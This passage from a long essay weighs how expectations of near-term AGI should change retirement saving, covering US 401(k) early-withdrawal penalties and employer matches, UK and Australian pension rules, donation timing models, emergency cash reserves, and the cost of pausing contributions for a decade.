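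Someone who has lost their job to AI is in this situation. If the 35-year-old is out of work at 45 and withdraws $60,000, they owe about $5,000 in federal income tax and a $6,000 penalty, and keep about $49,000. If they had taken the $60,000 as salary instead, they would have had only $45,600 after tax to invest in an ordinary account. A retirement account is therefore a better emergency fund for long unemployment than one might expect given the 10% penalty. It works worst for people who want to spend a lot while they are still earning well, because they pay a high tax rate on the withdrawal and may not be able to withdraw the money at all.

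Mowshowitz also wrote that emptying an account takes about a week. That may be true of an IRA or a former employer's 401(k), but not of a current employer's plan if the saver is under 59½. An employer's plan must also normally withhold 20% of the payment for income tax, so the saver won't have the full amount within a week. Anyone who wants money ready for a sudden crisis should keep some of it elsewhere.

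### How much difference the match makes

An employer match changes this calculation much more than tax-free growth does. If a saver puts in a dollar of salary and immediately takes it out, paying 24% income tax and the 10% penalty, they keep 66 cents. They would have kept 76 cents if they had taken the dollar as pay. The employer has to add about 15 cents to make up the difference, because 0.66 × 1.15 is about 0.76. Someone who pays 37% income tax needs a match of about 19%.

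The 35-year-old's employer adds 50 cents for each dollar they contribute, so a dollar of salary puts $1.50 in the account. If they withdraw it immediately, they keep 99 cents after 24% income tax and the 10% early-withdrawal penalty. If they had taken the dollar as pay, they would have kept 76 cents after tax. Contributing leaves them 30% ahead even with no growth, and any growth increases the lead.

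Over several years, a matched retirement account can come out well ahead of an ordinary one even if the saver empties it early. If the 35-year-old contributes $7,800 a year and earns 5% until they leave work at 45, the account will hold $147,000, including the match. Suppose they empty it in one year with no other income. At 2026 rates they pay about $24,000 in federal income tax and a $14,700 penalty, and keep about $108,000. If they had instead taken the $7,800 a year as pay and invested what was left after tax in an ordinary account, they would have about $72,000. Even if they had moved to a job paying $130,000 and emptied the old account while earning that salary, they would keep about $92,000.

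Even a person who is sure they will want the money at 45 should contribute enough to get the employer match. The exceptions are people who will need the money before they leave the job and people who expect to leave before the match belongs to them.

A worker always keeps their own contributions but may lose some or all of the employer's match by leaving before it vests. US law lets an employer keep the whole match if the worker leaves within three years, or hand it over gradually, with 20% vesting after two years and another 20% each year until the sixth. The 35-year-old needs about 30% of the match to vest to break even on an immediate withdrawal at 24% tax. On the gradual schedule, they would fall slightly short if they left after two years and come out ahead after three. A new employee who thinks AI will take their job within a year should check the schedule before counting on the match.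 However, an employer that lays off about a fifth or more of a plan's members in a short period usually has to let them keep the whole match.

Low-income workers will soon also get a match from the federal government. Percival reports that from the 2027 tax year the Saver's Match will add up to 50% of the first $2,000 an eligible worker saves each year, a maximum of $1,000, with payments starting in 2028. The 35-year-old earns too much to qualify. An eligible worker who thinks AGI will make savings pointless by 2028 won't value money that arrives then.

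The best account for unmatched savings depends more on the forecast. If the 35-year-old has a γ of 3 and saves $8,600, the last $800 gets no match. A Roth IRA suits that $800 well because they could withdraw it at any time, and only its gains would be hard to reach. An ordinary account may be better for someone with much larger unmatched savings in AI shares, because Shulman's warning applies to them. A pre-tax account suits people who expect to need the money mainly when they are out of work.

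### Lock-in outside the United States

Most of this reasoning depends on American law, which is unusually lenient about early withdrawals. One way to measure lock-in is to compare what a saver keeps from an early withdrawal with what they would keep at the normal age. An American who pays 15% income tax in both cases keeps 75 cents of each dollar withdrawn early and 85 cents of each dollar withdrawn at the normal age, so withdrawing early leaves them with 88% as much.

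In the United Kingdom, people can't normally draw on a private pension until they are 55, and the age rises to 57 on 6 April 2028. That is earlier than in the United States, but withdrawals before that age are rarely allowed. The main exception is for people who are too ill to work or have less than a year to live. If a scheme pays out early and no exception applies, the member owes a 40% charge on the payment, plus a 15% surcharge if they take a quarter or more of the pension within a year. Someone who emptied the account early would therefore keep 45p of each pound, about 53% of the 85p that a basic-rate taxpayer would keep by waiting, since a quarter of the pension is normally tax-free and the rest would be taxed at 20%.

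Early access is even more limited than that. The tax authority also charges the scheme for making unauthorised payments, so ordinary pension providers refuse to make them, and firms that offer to unlock a pension early are often running a scam. Mowshowitz's advice to withdraw the money if the end seems near is therefore of no practical use to a 35-year-old in London.

British savers have a good alternative in the individual savings account (ISA), which takes up to £20,000 a year and lets the owner withdraw at any time. Growth is tax-free, but contributions get no tax relief. For someone who pays 40% tax now and will pay 20% in retirement, a pound of salary is worth 60p in an ISA, or 85p in a pension after tax on withdrawal at 57, ignoring growth. If the money would be equally useful at any age, the pension is better only if the saver is more than about 70% likely to use it after 57. For someone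 who pays 20% throughout, the threshold is 94%. Many people who expect AGI within ten years would be below both thresholds.

An employer's contribution can reverse that result. If the employer matches each pound with another, the 40% taxpayer needs only about a 35% chance of using the money after 57 for the pension to be the better choice. Given their forecast, the London alignment researchers who reportedly paid only the minimum into their pensions acted reasonably, as long as the minimum got them the full employer contribution.

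The British means test favours pensions even more clearly than the American rules that Kaufman described. A person of working age with more than £16,000 in ordinary savings, including ISAs, can't get Universal Credit, the main benefit for people without work. An untouched pension doesn't count towards that limit. If AI takes someone's job at 45, they would have to live on £50,000 in an ISA until most of it was gone, but the same sum in a pension would still be there at 57.

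Australians have less choice about whether to save. Employers must pay 12% of ordinary earnings into superannuation, the workplace pension, and most workers can't take this as salary instead. The reader who regretted every dollar in their super could have avoided only the voluntary contributions. People born after June 1964 can access the money at 60 if they leave a job, or at 65 if they're still working.

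Australians can't withdraw their superannuation ("super") early by paying a penalty. The law allows early release for terminal illness, permanent incapacity, certain urgent expenses such as medical treatment, and severe financial hardship. To qualify for hardship, a person of working age generally must have received government income support for 26 weeks in a row, and can then withdraw up to A$10,000 in a year. First-time home buyers can withdraw up to A$50,000 of their voluntary contributions, plus an allowance for earnings. An Australian who expects AGI soon therefore has a strong reason to keep voluntary savings outside super, unless they are buying a first home.

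Governments sometimes relax these limits in a crisis. In 2020, Australia let people who had lost income because of the pandemic withdraw up to A$20,000 from super in two instalments, and they withdrew more than A$30 billion in total. The United States waived the 10% penalty that year on withdrawals of up to $100,000 for people affected by the pandemic. A government might well do the same if AI caused sudden mass unemployment, but that would not help savers who wanted the money before the crisis, while they still had jobs and the time to enjoy it.

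## Spending, giving away or keeping at hand the money not saved

The 35-year-old who cuts their 401(k) contribution from $13,000 a year to $7,800 takes home about $3,950 more after tax. The calculation behind that cut assumed they would use the extra money about as well as the rest of their pay. If they spend it on slightly more expensive versions of things they already buy, they might as well have left it in the account.

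People who stop saving for retirement could instead travel, donate, build up a cash reserve or take time off work. Someone who mainly fears extinction has a reason to travel soon, while someone who mainly fears losing their job has a reason to keep the cash.

### Taking the trip now

John-Clark Levin, the AI researcher who wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, argues for spending with the example of a family trip to Italy. He puts the chance of AGI at more than 50% before 2030 and more than 80% before 2037, and he expects it to go either very well or very badly. He concludes that the family should go now, because they will be richer and hardly miss the money in 2040 if AGI goes well, and they may be dead if it goes badly.

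He doesn't recommend running up credit card debt. He later explained that he meant people in their twenties and thirties who are saving for a retirement in a world much like 2026. His rule that they should usually spend a dollar today rather than after 2050 makes sense for the 35-year-old's unmatched contributions but not the matched ones.

Denkenberger is less keen on hurrying through a bucket list. He argues that if AGI goes well, the things on the list will become much easier and cheaper, so people who expect a good outcome can wait and donate the money instead.

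This weakens Levin's claim that the trip makes sense either way. In a future where everyone is well off, someone who put off the trip to Italy can still go, and stay longer, so they lose only the pleasure of going earlier. The reason to go soon is that they might die first or end up too poor to travel.

The strength of that reason depends on how long the delay would be. If the 35-year-old sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, the chance of extinction is 15% over about fourteen years. Putting the trip off for one year then adds about one percentage point to the chance of never going. For someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next decade, a year's delay adds about seven points. Waiting until retirement is much riskier, because the 35-year-old's forecast implies a 21% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

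In a discussion of the post, Levin used $7,500 as the price of the trip. The 35-year-old would have that much after about two years of smaller contributions, so they could go in 2028 without borrowing. Waiting would carry roughly a 2% chance of missing Italy altogether.

### How far to live for the present

Mowshowitz also thinks people should do the most important things on their list early and give fun a somewhat higher priority. But he advises against just trying to have a good time while it lasts, because he expects the fun to wear off and leave them dreading the future.

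He argues more broadly that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is likely. The bills for living extravagantly arrive within a few years, even on the shortest timelines he had seen. Someone who isn't ready for a normal future has fewer choices as soon as trouble appears. Their family needs them to be ready, and the people they work with may judge them by whether they are. They also lose touch with people who are still planning ordinary lives.

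Mowshowitz adds that a mistake becomes hard to admit if the consequences of admitting it are too dire. People who have spent their pension have a strong motive to keep believing they won't need one. This seems like a good reason to keep any change in spending small enough to reverse, especially for someone whose forecast has already moved several times.

Mowshowitz's claim that living for the moment soon feels empty has less evidence behind it. He offers it as a prediction about himself and grants that people differ. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread with some answers from 2022, one person had lost their inhibitions and was enjoying the moment, and another recommended living for today. A third person's choices were close to what Mowshowitz recommends. They had considered giving up their plan to earn money and retire early, but kept to it because having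 no nest egg would make them anxious. They were also planning a trip to Thailand that they had always wanted to take, and thought shorter timelines had influenced this a little.

People described similar adjustments in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread. Many of the answers seem to predate GPT-4's release in 2023. One person used to aim to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30% to 50%. They found it hard to imagine that their savings rate would matter if transformative AI came within ten years. Another had sought counselling after their forecast shortened by about 20 years in a few months, a change they compared to a terminal diagnosis. They were still saving for retirement but spending more freely on their quality of life and throwing more parties. A third had opted out of workplace pensions. These people chose to answer, so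 their accounts don't show how common such changes are.

If the 35-year-old spent the $3,950, their spending would rise by about 4%, too little to make their life feel empty or exciting. Mowshowitz's warning matters more to people who stop saving entirely, borrow to spend or empty their accounts.

### Experiences that cannot wait

Levin's advice about elderly relatives is easier to accept than his advice about Italy. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a healthy 200, but that most people now in their 80s and 90s will die before the medicine that would save them arrives. Those readers would probably see more of their grandparents and put off hiking in the Andes. He recognises that visits and holidays can compete for the same time and money, but suspects most people can make room for more of both.

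This advice holds in almost any future. Old people will die at the usual ages if AGI never comes, and even if it arrives and turns out well, it may be too late for them. The 35-year-old doesn't need a precise forecast to justify the spending. Suppose their father is 78, lives a flight away and sees them for six days a year. If he lives for another ten years, they have 60 days left together. If $3,950 a year pays for four more visits of two or three days each, they would have about 160.

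Some things also have to be done while a person is still physically able. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, a 34-year-old wanted to visit certain climbing crags while they still could. They had also stopped buying longevity supplements, although they worried more about frailty, dementia and poverty in old age than about dying. Those worries are a reason both to climb now and to keep paying into a pension.

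Levin lists having children among the things that can wait, because he expects fertility medicine to advance so much in the 2030s that having a child in one's 40s will be roughly as routine as in one's 30s today. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends most of his list but disagrees most strongly with this item. Mowshowitz also tells people to have children, because he thinks it is better to exist for a while than never to exist. But one parent in the forum thread wrote that they and their wife really wanted a second child and had put it off indefinitely in 2020, when the parent began to expect AGI much sooner.

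Postponing children is risky even for someone optimistic about AI. If they wait until 45 and the medicine they were counting on hasn't arrived, they may be unable to have children, whereas they could still take a postponed trip to Italy at 50. For anyone who wants children soon, having them is probably a better use of the money than anything else on Levin's list, though $3,950 a year won't cover much of the cost.

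### Giving it away before AGI

Donors have a stronger reason than tourists to act early. If AI kills everyone, money that might have helped prevent it becomes useless. If AI makes the world rich, many other people will be able to pay to solve whatever problems remain. Denkenberger therefore advises effective altruists to donate much of what they don't put into retirement, whether to reduce existential risk, help animals or fight poverty. He adds that expecting AGI soon may change which projects they want to fund within each cause. A commenter gave the example of campaigns for companies to promise better treatment of animals by some distant date, which may achieve nothing if AGI comes first.

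Michael Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) offers a simple model of how quickly a donor should give away a lump sum. Dickens earned a lot at a startup, now earns little, and keeps much of the money in a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity. He assumes that his money will stop mattering at the singularity and wants to give the same amount every year until then. He spreads his giving over time because early gifts can have effects that build on one another, later gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which advantage is greater.

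If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give away 20% of the original sum each year, or 10% if it was ten years away. If he thinks the two dates equally likely, he splits the fund in half and gives each half away at one of these rates. He then gives 15% of the original sum in each of the first five years (half of 20% plus half of 10%) and 5% in each of the next five, if the world lasts that long. If the singularity comes at the five-year mark, a quarter of the fund is left over.

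With more possible dates, the share to give in year T is

Σ p(t) / t, summed over every t from T onwards

where p(t) is the chance that the singularity comes in t years. Dickens tried two differently shaped forecasts, both with a median of seven years. Each called for giving about 20% in the first year and less as time went on. A donor who knew the date was seven years away would give only 14% a year. Uncertainty raises the early amount because short timelines call for very large gifts. A date three years away requires 33% a year, while one twenty years away still requires 5%. Dickens recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, since every year without a singularity changes the forecast.

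A forecast like the 35-year-old's leads to much slower giving. Suppose a donor sees a 50% chance that the singularity is 10 years away, a 20% chance that it is 22 years away and a 30% chance that it is 40. The formula gives 6.7% a year for the first ten years, about 1.7% for the next twelve and 0.75% after that. The 35-year-old doesn't need the model for the $3,950, however, because they receive it in yearly amounts and can spread their donations by giving each amount away when they get it.

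The model leaves out investment returns. A commenter objected that these could be enormous, and thought 50% to 100% a year was a reasonable expectation for funds that bet on AI. They estimated that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital and could grow to the vast majority, which would multiply an investment by about 30 over the coming decade. That works out at about 40% a year, which is below the commenter's range but far above the 5% that Dickens normally assumes.

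Such returns would change the answer. Suppose money has a 10% chance of becoming useless each year. A dollar invested for a year at a 5% return then provides 94.5 cents of useful giving on average, and at 50% it provides $1.35. Dickens replied that nobody can infer the higher figure from a few very good years. Shares that have done especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful funds have tended to fall back to average. He accepted that AI shares might be a good investment, but wanted a reason to think their prices were still too low.

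Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* makes a more ambitious case for waiting. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss whether donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible. Charities now struggle to find enough good staff, but they could then use AI researchers to develop defences against engineered diseases, for example. MacAskill and Davidson also consider the risks that donors may lose their good intentions while they wait, and that charities may need years of practical experience that AI labour can't replace.

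Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that large donors should give 30% to 50% of their present budgets before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% MacAskill suggested in a draft. Many future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow too. In one of Carol N's examples, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of a year's philanthropic funding now. If the donor waited until the money had grown tenfold, the $10 billion would be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total. Funding new charities early also gives them time to work out what to do and earn people's trust.

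The reply is persuasive if a donation's effect depends on its share of total funding, but less so if each dollar still buys a fixed amount of something useful, such as vaccines. A commenter pointed out a deeper disagreement. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ hugely in how good they are, so he thinks donors will still have a lot to influence after the danger of extinction has passed.

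This dispute mostly doesn't affect the 35-year-old, because MacAskill himself thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $3,950 to give won't struggle to find enough good projects this year, as a billionaire might. If they want some money to give later, they can use the $7,800 a year that still goes into their 401(k). An altruist may therefore value those savings even if they turn out not to need them for themselves.

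People can give away too much too early. In the comments on *Donating 80% while it still counts*, one donor said they had made so many of their planned donations early that they had very little left in liquid assets. They can't ask the charities for the money back if they lose their job to AI.

### Keeping cash for a job loss

People who expect to lose work to AI have a reason to save more for use in the next few years, even if they save less for old age. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) recommends large savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. Levin doubts that most of his readers have time to save enough to live on for life if their labour becomes worthless, but he still endorses an emergency fund. A commenter replied that savings too small to last a lifetime can still support someone for longer.

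The commenter's point matters most if the bad period is short. In the LessWrong thread, a recently qualified doctor in India expected severe unemployment to come soon but last only a few years before AI either solved everything or killed everyone. He thought his existing savings would probably last through it. He also hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years, because he doubted India could afford to support people who lost their jobs.

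Whether the 35-year-old should keep cash or spend it on a holiday depends partly on how likely they are to lose their job. Suppose they see a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, and a long spell without work would halve their spending. During that spell, a dollar would be worth twice as much to them as it is now if γ is 1, or four times as much if γ is 2. If they keep their job, the dollar will be worth about as much to them later as it is now. Keeping it is better than spending it now if the chance of a long spell without work is above 10% when γ is 1, or about 3% when γ is 2. An office worker who takes short timelines seriously would probably put the chance above both figures.

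They should therefore build the reserve before they go to Italy, but they can stop adding to it eventually, because each extra dollar is less useful than the last. The 401(k) can also support them through long unemployment once they have left the employer. Cash is mainly for the months before they can draw on the 401(k), and for troubles that don't end the job, such as a pay cut or the cost of retraining. If they could live on $60,000 a year, a six-month reserve would be $30,000. Someone who started from nothing and saved $3,950 a year would have only about four months' expenses after five years, so they would need to save faster.

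A reserve also provides some of the flexibility that Denkenberger ranks above savings, since a person with six months of expenses in the bank can turn down a bad job or learn a new trade. For disasters such as cyberattacks and pandemics, *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?* recommends a much smaller effort of about a week's work and a few hundred pounds, spent on cheap preparations that are useful in many different emergencies.

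### Working less

Time off is another way to spend savings, because people who work fewer hours either save less or draw on what they have. The $5,200 of salary that the 35-year-old no longer contributes each year is 4% of their pay, or what they earn in about ten working days. If their employer allows unpaid leave, they could take those days off and keep their other spending about the same.

For some people, free time is the main thing money can buy. A reader of Levin's post wrote that few purchases would improve their life in 2026, and that money mattered most to them up to the point where they could live on their investments without working. That is a good reason for someone close to that point to save. The 35-year-old would need about $1.5 million to draw $60,000 a year at 4%. Starting from nothing and putting in the original $16,900 a year with the match, they would need about 35 years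 at a 5% return. If they want free time before AGI, they will have to take it in smaller amounts.

But people who expect AI to replace their labour should be careful about giving up pay now. If they are right and they survive, they will have plenty of free time later and may have no wages. By taking a year off at 36, they could miss some of the best-paid work they will ever have. The argument for taking leave is stronger when it is for something that can't wait, such as caring for a dying parent or spending time with a small child.

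Short timelines lead some people to work harder instead. The parent who had put off a second child was spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work, while their wife and child lived in Boston. With the 30-year timelines they held in 2019, the parent would probably have been looking to settle in Boston, even if that made them somewhat less productive.

One person in the LessWrong thread, formerly an enthusiast for early retirement, had made large sacrifices throughout their twenties to save as much as possible. They later came to expect AGI sooner and so began spending more. They also took some time off during the Covid pandemic, found that not working didn't suit them, and wished they had learned this before saving so hard to retire early. Anyone thinking of giving up years of pay could try a month of unpaid leave first.

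## What stopping costs if AGI comes late

Suppose the 35-year-old stops contributing to the 401(k) altogether, which is further than their forecast justifies going. Ten years later AGI hasn't arrived, they still have their job, and they go back to contributing $13,000 a year.

### A ten-year pause

With twenty years of contributions instead of thirty, the balance at 65 is

$16,900 × (1.05²⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $16,900 × 33.07 ≈ $559,000

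instead of $1.12 million. They miss a third of the contributions but lose half of the money, because the missing contributions would have grown for longest. Spread over thirty years of retirement at the same 5% return, the savings pay about $36,000 a year instead of $73,000. With Social Security of $52,000, they live on $88,000 a year instead of $125,000, or 29% less. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, puts the average benefit for 2027 at about $2,170 a month, or $26,000 a year, and a saver who received only that would live on 37% less.

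In exchange, they had $98,800 more take-home pay over the ten years. About $434,000 of the $564,000 shortfall is what their own contributions would have grown to, which they gave up to spend that money early. The other $130,000 is the employer's match and its growth, which they gave up for nothing. At 45 the lost match would have been worth about $49,000. Tiarsmith gives a similar figure, roughly $50,000, for a decade without a match on a salary of $80,000.

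To still reach $1.12 million, the worker and employer would together have to contribute about $34,000 a year for the remaining twenty years, twice the original amount. The employer still adds only $3,900, so the worker's own contribution rises from $13,000 to about $30,100, or 23% of salary. Ignoring tax, the worker's spending would fall from $130,000 a year during the pause to about $100,000.

This just fits under the 2027 limits of $25,500 a year, or $34,000 from age 50 if the plan allows it. Percival adds that the limit is $37,250 for people turning 60 to 63. From 45 to 49, the saver could put the remaining $4,600 or so a year in a Roth IRA. They could also contribute the maximum to the 401(k) every year from 45 and finish with about $1.16 million. Their contributions would stay well below the separate cap on worker and employer contributions combined, which the law firm Seyfarth gives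 as $72,000 for 2026.

After a longer pause of fifteen years, the worker would need to contribute about $48,000 a year from age 50. That is more than the $42,600 a year that someone that age can put into a 401(k) and an IRA combined, based on Newsroom America's figures for 2027.

If the 35-year-old instead contributes $7,800 a year during those ten years, enough for the full match, the balance at 65 is about $949,000. Keeping 60% of their contributions cuts the shortfall by 69%, from $564,000 to $174,000. They could make up the rest by contributing $18,200 a year from age 45.

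The length of the pause also matters a good deal. Stopping completely for five years and then resuming leaves a shortfall of about $316,000, which takes $19,600 a year to make up.

### How age and returns change the cost

The table shows what a complete ten-year pause costs people who start it at different ages, assuming the same contributions, a 5% return and retirement at 65.

| Age when the pause starts | Shortfall at 65 | Worker's yearly contribution needed afterwards to catch up |
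|---|---|---|
| 25 | $919,000 | $26,800 |
| 35 | $564,000 | $30,100 |
| 45 | $346,000 | $40,500 |
| 55 | $213,000 | No working years left |

Young savers who pause lose the most money by 65 but find it easiest to catch up. Advice that emphasizes decades of missed growth can therefore make a pause at 25 sound riskier than it is. A 45-year-old who pauses loses less money but, to catch up, must then save 31% of a $130,000 salary for ten years, at an age when finding another well-paid job may be difficult.

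Higher returns make a pause more expensive. For the 35-year-old, the shortfall is about $350,000 at a 3% return and $904,000 at 7%. The contribution needed to catch up rises from about $26,000 a year to $35,000, which is slightly more than the combined 401(k) and IRA limit for people under 50.

### Asymmetric regret

Many people who recommend saving despite short timelines rely on asymmetric regret, the claim that having saved needlessly hurts less than reaching old age without savings. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post against long-term planning made this argument and added that old age without savings is especially bad for someone used to spending their whole income. After ten years without contributions, the 35-year-old would be used to a standard of living they couldn't keep.

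Regret here means how much worse a person does in a given future than they would have done with the best choice for that future. The table compares three choices, ignoring tax and assuming that $13,000 a year is the right amount to save if AGI comes late.

| Choice at 35 | AGI arrives at 45 and savings aren't needed | AGI comes too late to affect retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Save $13,000 a year | Spent 10% less than possible for ten years | No regret |
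| Stop for ten years, then resume | No regret | 29% less to spend throughout retirement, after spending 11% more for ten years |
| Stop for good | No regret | 58% less to spend throughout retirement, after spending 11% more for thirty years |

If every year of life counts equally, the claim is right by a wide margin. A mistaken ten-year pause in saving then hurts about nine times as much as ten years of needless saving when risk aversion (γ) is 1, and about thirteen times as much when γ is 3.

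But the 35-year-old may not give every year's spending equal weight. Each dollar they save grows to $4.32, so saving $13,000 a year can be right in an ordinary future only if they give a year of retirement spending about a quarter of the weight of a year's spending now. With that weighting, a mistaken ten-year pause does about two-thirds as much harm as ten years of needless saving when γ is 1, about the same when γ is 2, and 1.7 times as much when γ is 3. Stopping for good still does more harm than needless saving, about twice as much when γ is 1 and about eleven times as much when γ is 3.

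The argument is therefore strong against stopping for good but doubtful against a pause that really ends after ten years. At 65, the same person would probably object to having their spending counted at a quarter of its value. People who appeal to regret usually imagine how the saver will feel at 65, so they side with the older self without saying why.

Another version of the argument is based on the fact that the dead can't regret having saved, but someone who saves for ten years and then dies in a catastrophe still went without $98,800 while they were alive. Savings can also matter if AGI comes early, so the saver should weight the table's last column by q instead of by the chance that AGI comes late.

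Some people go further and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret. If every year counts equally, this means saving, because its worst-case regret is ten years of spending 10% less. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the choice is the same whether the chance of late AGI is 90% or one in a million. If the saver can contribute any amount, the rule gives the amount that makes regret equal in the two futures.

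A person who maximises expected value instead multiplies the outcome in each future by its probability. They can do the same with regrets and will reach the same decision. Regret in a future is the best result possible there minus the result of the option chosen, so

expected regret = (average of the best possible results) − (expected value of the option)

The first term is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected value. If every year counts equally and γ is 1, a complete ten-year pause is better than saving $13,000 a year only if q is below about 0.10. If retirement spending gets a quarter of the weight, the threshold rises to about 0.61, or 0.37 with γ at 3. At that weight, a pause is better than contributing $7,800 to get the match only if q is below about 0.49 with γ at 1, or 0.26 with γ at 3. The 35-year-old's q is 0.545,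 so they should keep getting the match even if they care much less about retirement than about the present.

Ignoring probabilities has some appeal when nobody trusts them, and the 35% chance that savings still matter after AGI is weakly supported. But the answer then depends on which futures are included. If the table included the LessWrong commenter's scenario, in which $1,000 grows to $1 trillion and buys parts of galaxies, the regret of not saving there would exceed every other regret, and under the rule the 35-year-old should save every spare dollar. Mowshowitz calls the personal consequences of being wrong a key consideration, but wants people to weigh them together with the value of being right and the probability of each. Asymmetric regret is a good reason for caution when it is weighed this way.

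### Gwern's argument that savers can stop and start again

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, made the best case for stopping in the February 2024 LessWrong discussion of Kaufman's post. Another commenter had advised people to hedge in case they live to retire, and Gwern asked whether they need to. He began with researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, who are said to have stopped saving early in the Cold War, and noted that nobody had mentioned any of them ending up poor.

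Gwern gave several reasons why they wouldn't have. Highly skilled office workers can keep earning into old age, unlike construction workers whose backs give out. Anyone who stops saving and is still alive after a decade or two can start again, having learned a great deal in the meantime. Gwern expected many AGI forecasts to expire within five years, by which time deep learning, the method behind current AI, would either look much scarier or have come to a halt. Within ten years, he thought, few excuses for a delay would be left.

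Gwern also thought that people who turn out to be wrong about the danger would be well placed to recover. If AGI arrives and proves safe, it should bring enormous growth, so someone who resumes saving then would be investing at the start of what might be the greatest boom in history. People who save and then die would have saved for nothing, and optimists who save are moving money from when they are poor to when they will be rich. He thought optimists should spend now or insure against bad outcomes.

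The claim that people can start again is mostly right, as the catch-up calculation shows. But they permanently lose the employer match for the years they skip, and they can't carry forward their unused contribution allowance, which comes to about $255,000 over ten years at the 2027 limit.

Saving is also reversible. If the 35-year-old keeps contributing and becomes sure at 40 that a catastrophe is near, they can leave the job, empty the account and still come out ahead on the matched part after tax and penalty. Someone who expects to learn more therefore has a reason to choose the option that costs least to undo, which is to keep making matched contributions. The exception is a catastrophe that comes without warning and leaves no time to spend the money.

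The next few years will probably provide evidence about when AGI will arrive, though not always the kind Gwern's argument requires. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI at 15% for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and at about 22% for the whole period after 2035. The AI Futures Project cites this comment in its record of his forecasts. AGI didn't arrive in 2024 or 2025, and 2026 is nearly over. If he had learned nothing else, ruling out all three years would move his median to about 2033 and raise the chance of AGI after 2035 to 40%.

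In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast in November that an AI able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In their previous forecasts, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it now appears to have done. Gwern was right that the picture would change quickly, and so far it has become scarier.

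However, this evidence is about when AGI will arrive. It shows much less about whether governments will share the gains, which q also depends on. A saver may not learn whether they will until AGI has reduced the saver's pay, when it will be too late to start saving.

The claim that skilled people can keep earning is the weakest part of the argument. When nuclear war didn't happen, employers needed analysts as much as before. But AI that falls short of transforming the world could still do much of an analyst's work. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, on the same assumption that nobody slows development. Office workers, who would once have been the most likely to keep earning, may then be among the first to lose their income. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, thinks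 changes in people's pay and largest bills matter more than whether AI makes services cheaper.

If the 35-year-old resumes saving at 45 on a salary of $87,000 because AI has pushed down pay by a third, catching up would take 36% of their salary. A plan to save later tends to fail in the futures where savings matter most, because pay tends to be lower in those futures. Gwern's claim is more plausible if AI progress stalls, because office work should then remain well paid.

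Whether the boom he predicts would make up for the missed saving depends on when shares rise. Suppose someone stops saving at 35 and resumes at 45. If shares return 5% a year during the pause and 12% a year for the following twenty years, the saver would have $1.22 million at 65, more than the $1.12 million from saving throughout in an ordinary economy. If shares instead return 12% a year during the pause and 5% afterwards, the saver would have $559,000, while someone who never stopped would have $1.35 million.

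The boom could easily come before AI is proven safe, since investors don't have to wait for proof to bid up shares. By the time a cautious saver starts investing again, prices may already reflect much of the good news. A late saver also needs wages to invest, and safe AGI might reduce wages, though perhaps not for many years if Barnett is right.

Stopping would cost less if the AI boom disappointed. A column in the Jewish World Review describes a future in which data centres don't pay off, the market falls and it takes years to recover. If shares lost 40% of their value just before the 35-year-old resumed saving, the pause would leave them about $338,000 short at 65 instead of $564,000, because they would have had less money in the market when it fell. The column is still right that people would need savings in this future, since a government with lower tax revenue would have trouble paying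 for pensions.

Another commenter argued to Gwern that money might buy early access to a treatment for ageing, which could cost a few million dollars for its first ten years. Gwern thought this required an unlikely coincidence, because the treatment would have to arrive just before the person died, at a price they could afford only if they had saved. The commenter replied that the period when someone could die because they couldn't afford the treatment would last ten years, and perhaps twenty or thirty. Gwern's objection is mostly right about a ten-year pause in saving. Neither $559,000 nor $1.12 million would buy the treatment at first, and someone with half as much money would have to wait longer, but only until the price halved.

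### When to start saving again

All of this assumes that the saver resumes saving. A LessWrong commenter advised someone with a very uncertain forecast to save normally and change nothing until there were strong signs that AGI was five to ten years away. When another user asked what those signs would be, the commenter couldn't name any good ones. People who have stopped saving have the same difficulty identifying signs that they should resume. They also have a motive not to notice such signs, so they should choose them in advance.

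On the day the 35-year-old cuts their contribution, they should write down the old and new amounts, what they will do with the difference, and the date of the next review. They should also record the chance of AGI by several dates, including one near retirement, and the chance that savings will still matter if AGI arrives (q). In the example, these are 50% by 2040, 70% by 2056, and a q of 0.545.

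They also need a definition of AGI that lets them tell whether it has arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with milestones would have been better. The post restates the prediction in testable terms and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. A saver's milestone might be that AI can do their job without supervision by 2030.

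When a forecast date passes without AGI, q should rise even if nothing else changes. The table uses the earlier version of the 35-year-old's forecast, in which the chance that savings still matter is 25% if AGI arrives by 2040 and 60% if it arrives later. It spreads the 50% chance of AGI by 2040 evenly over the years until then.

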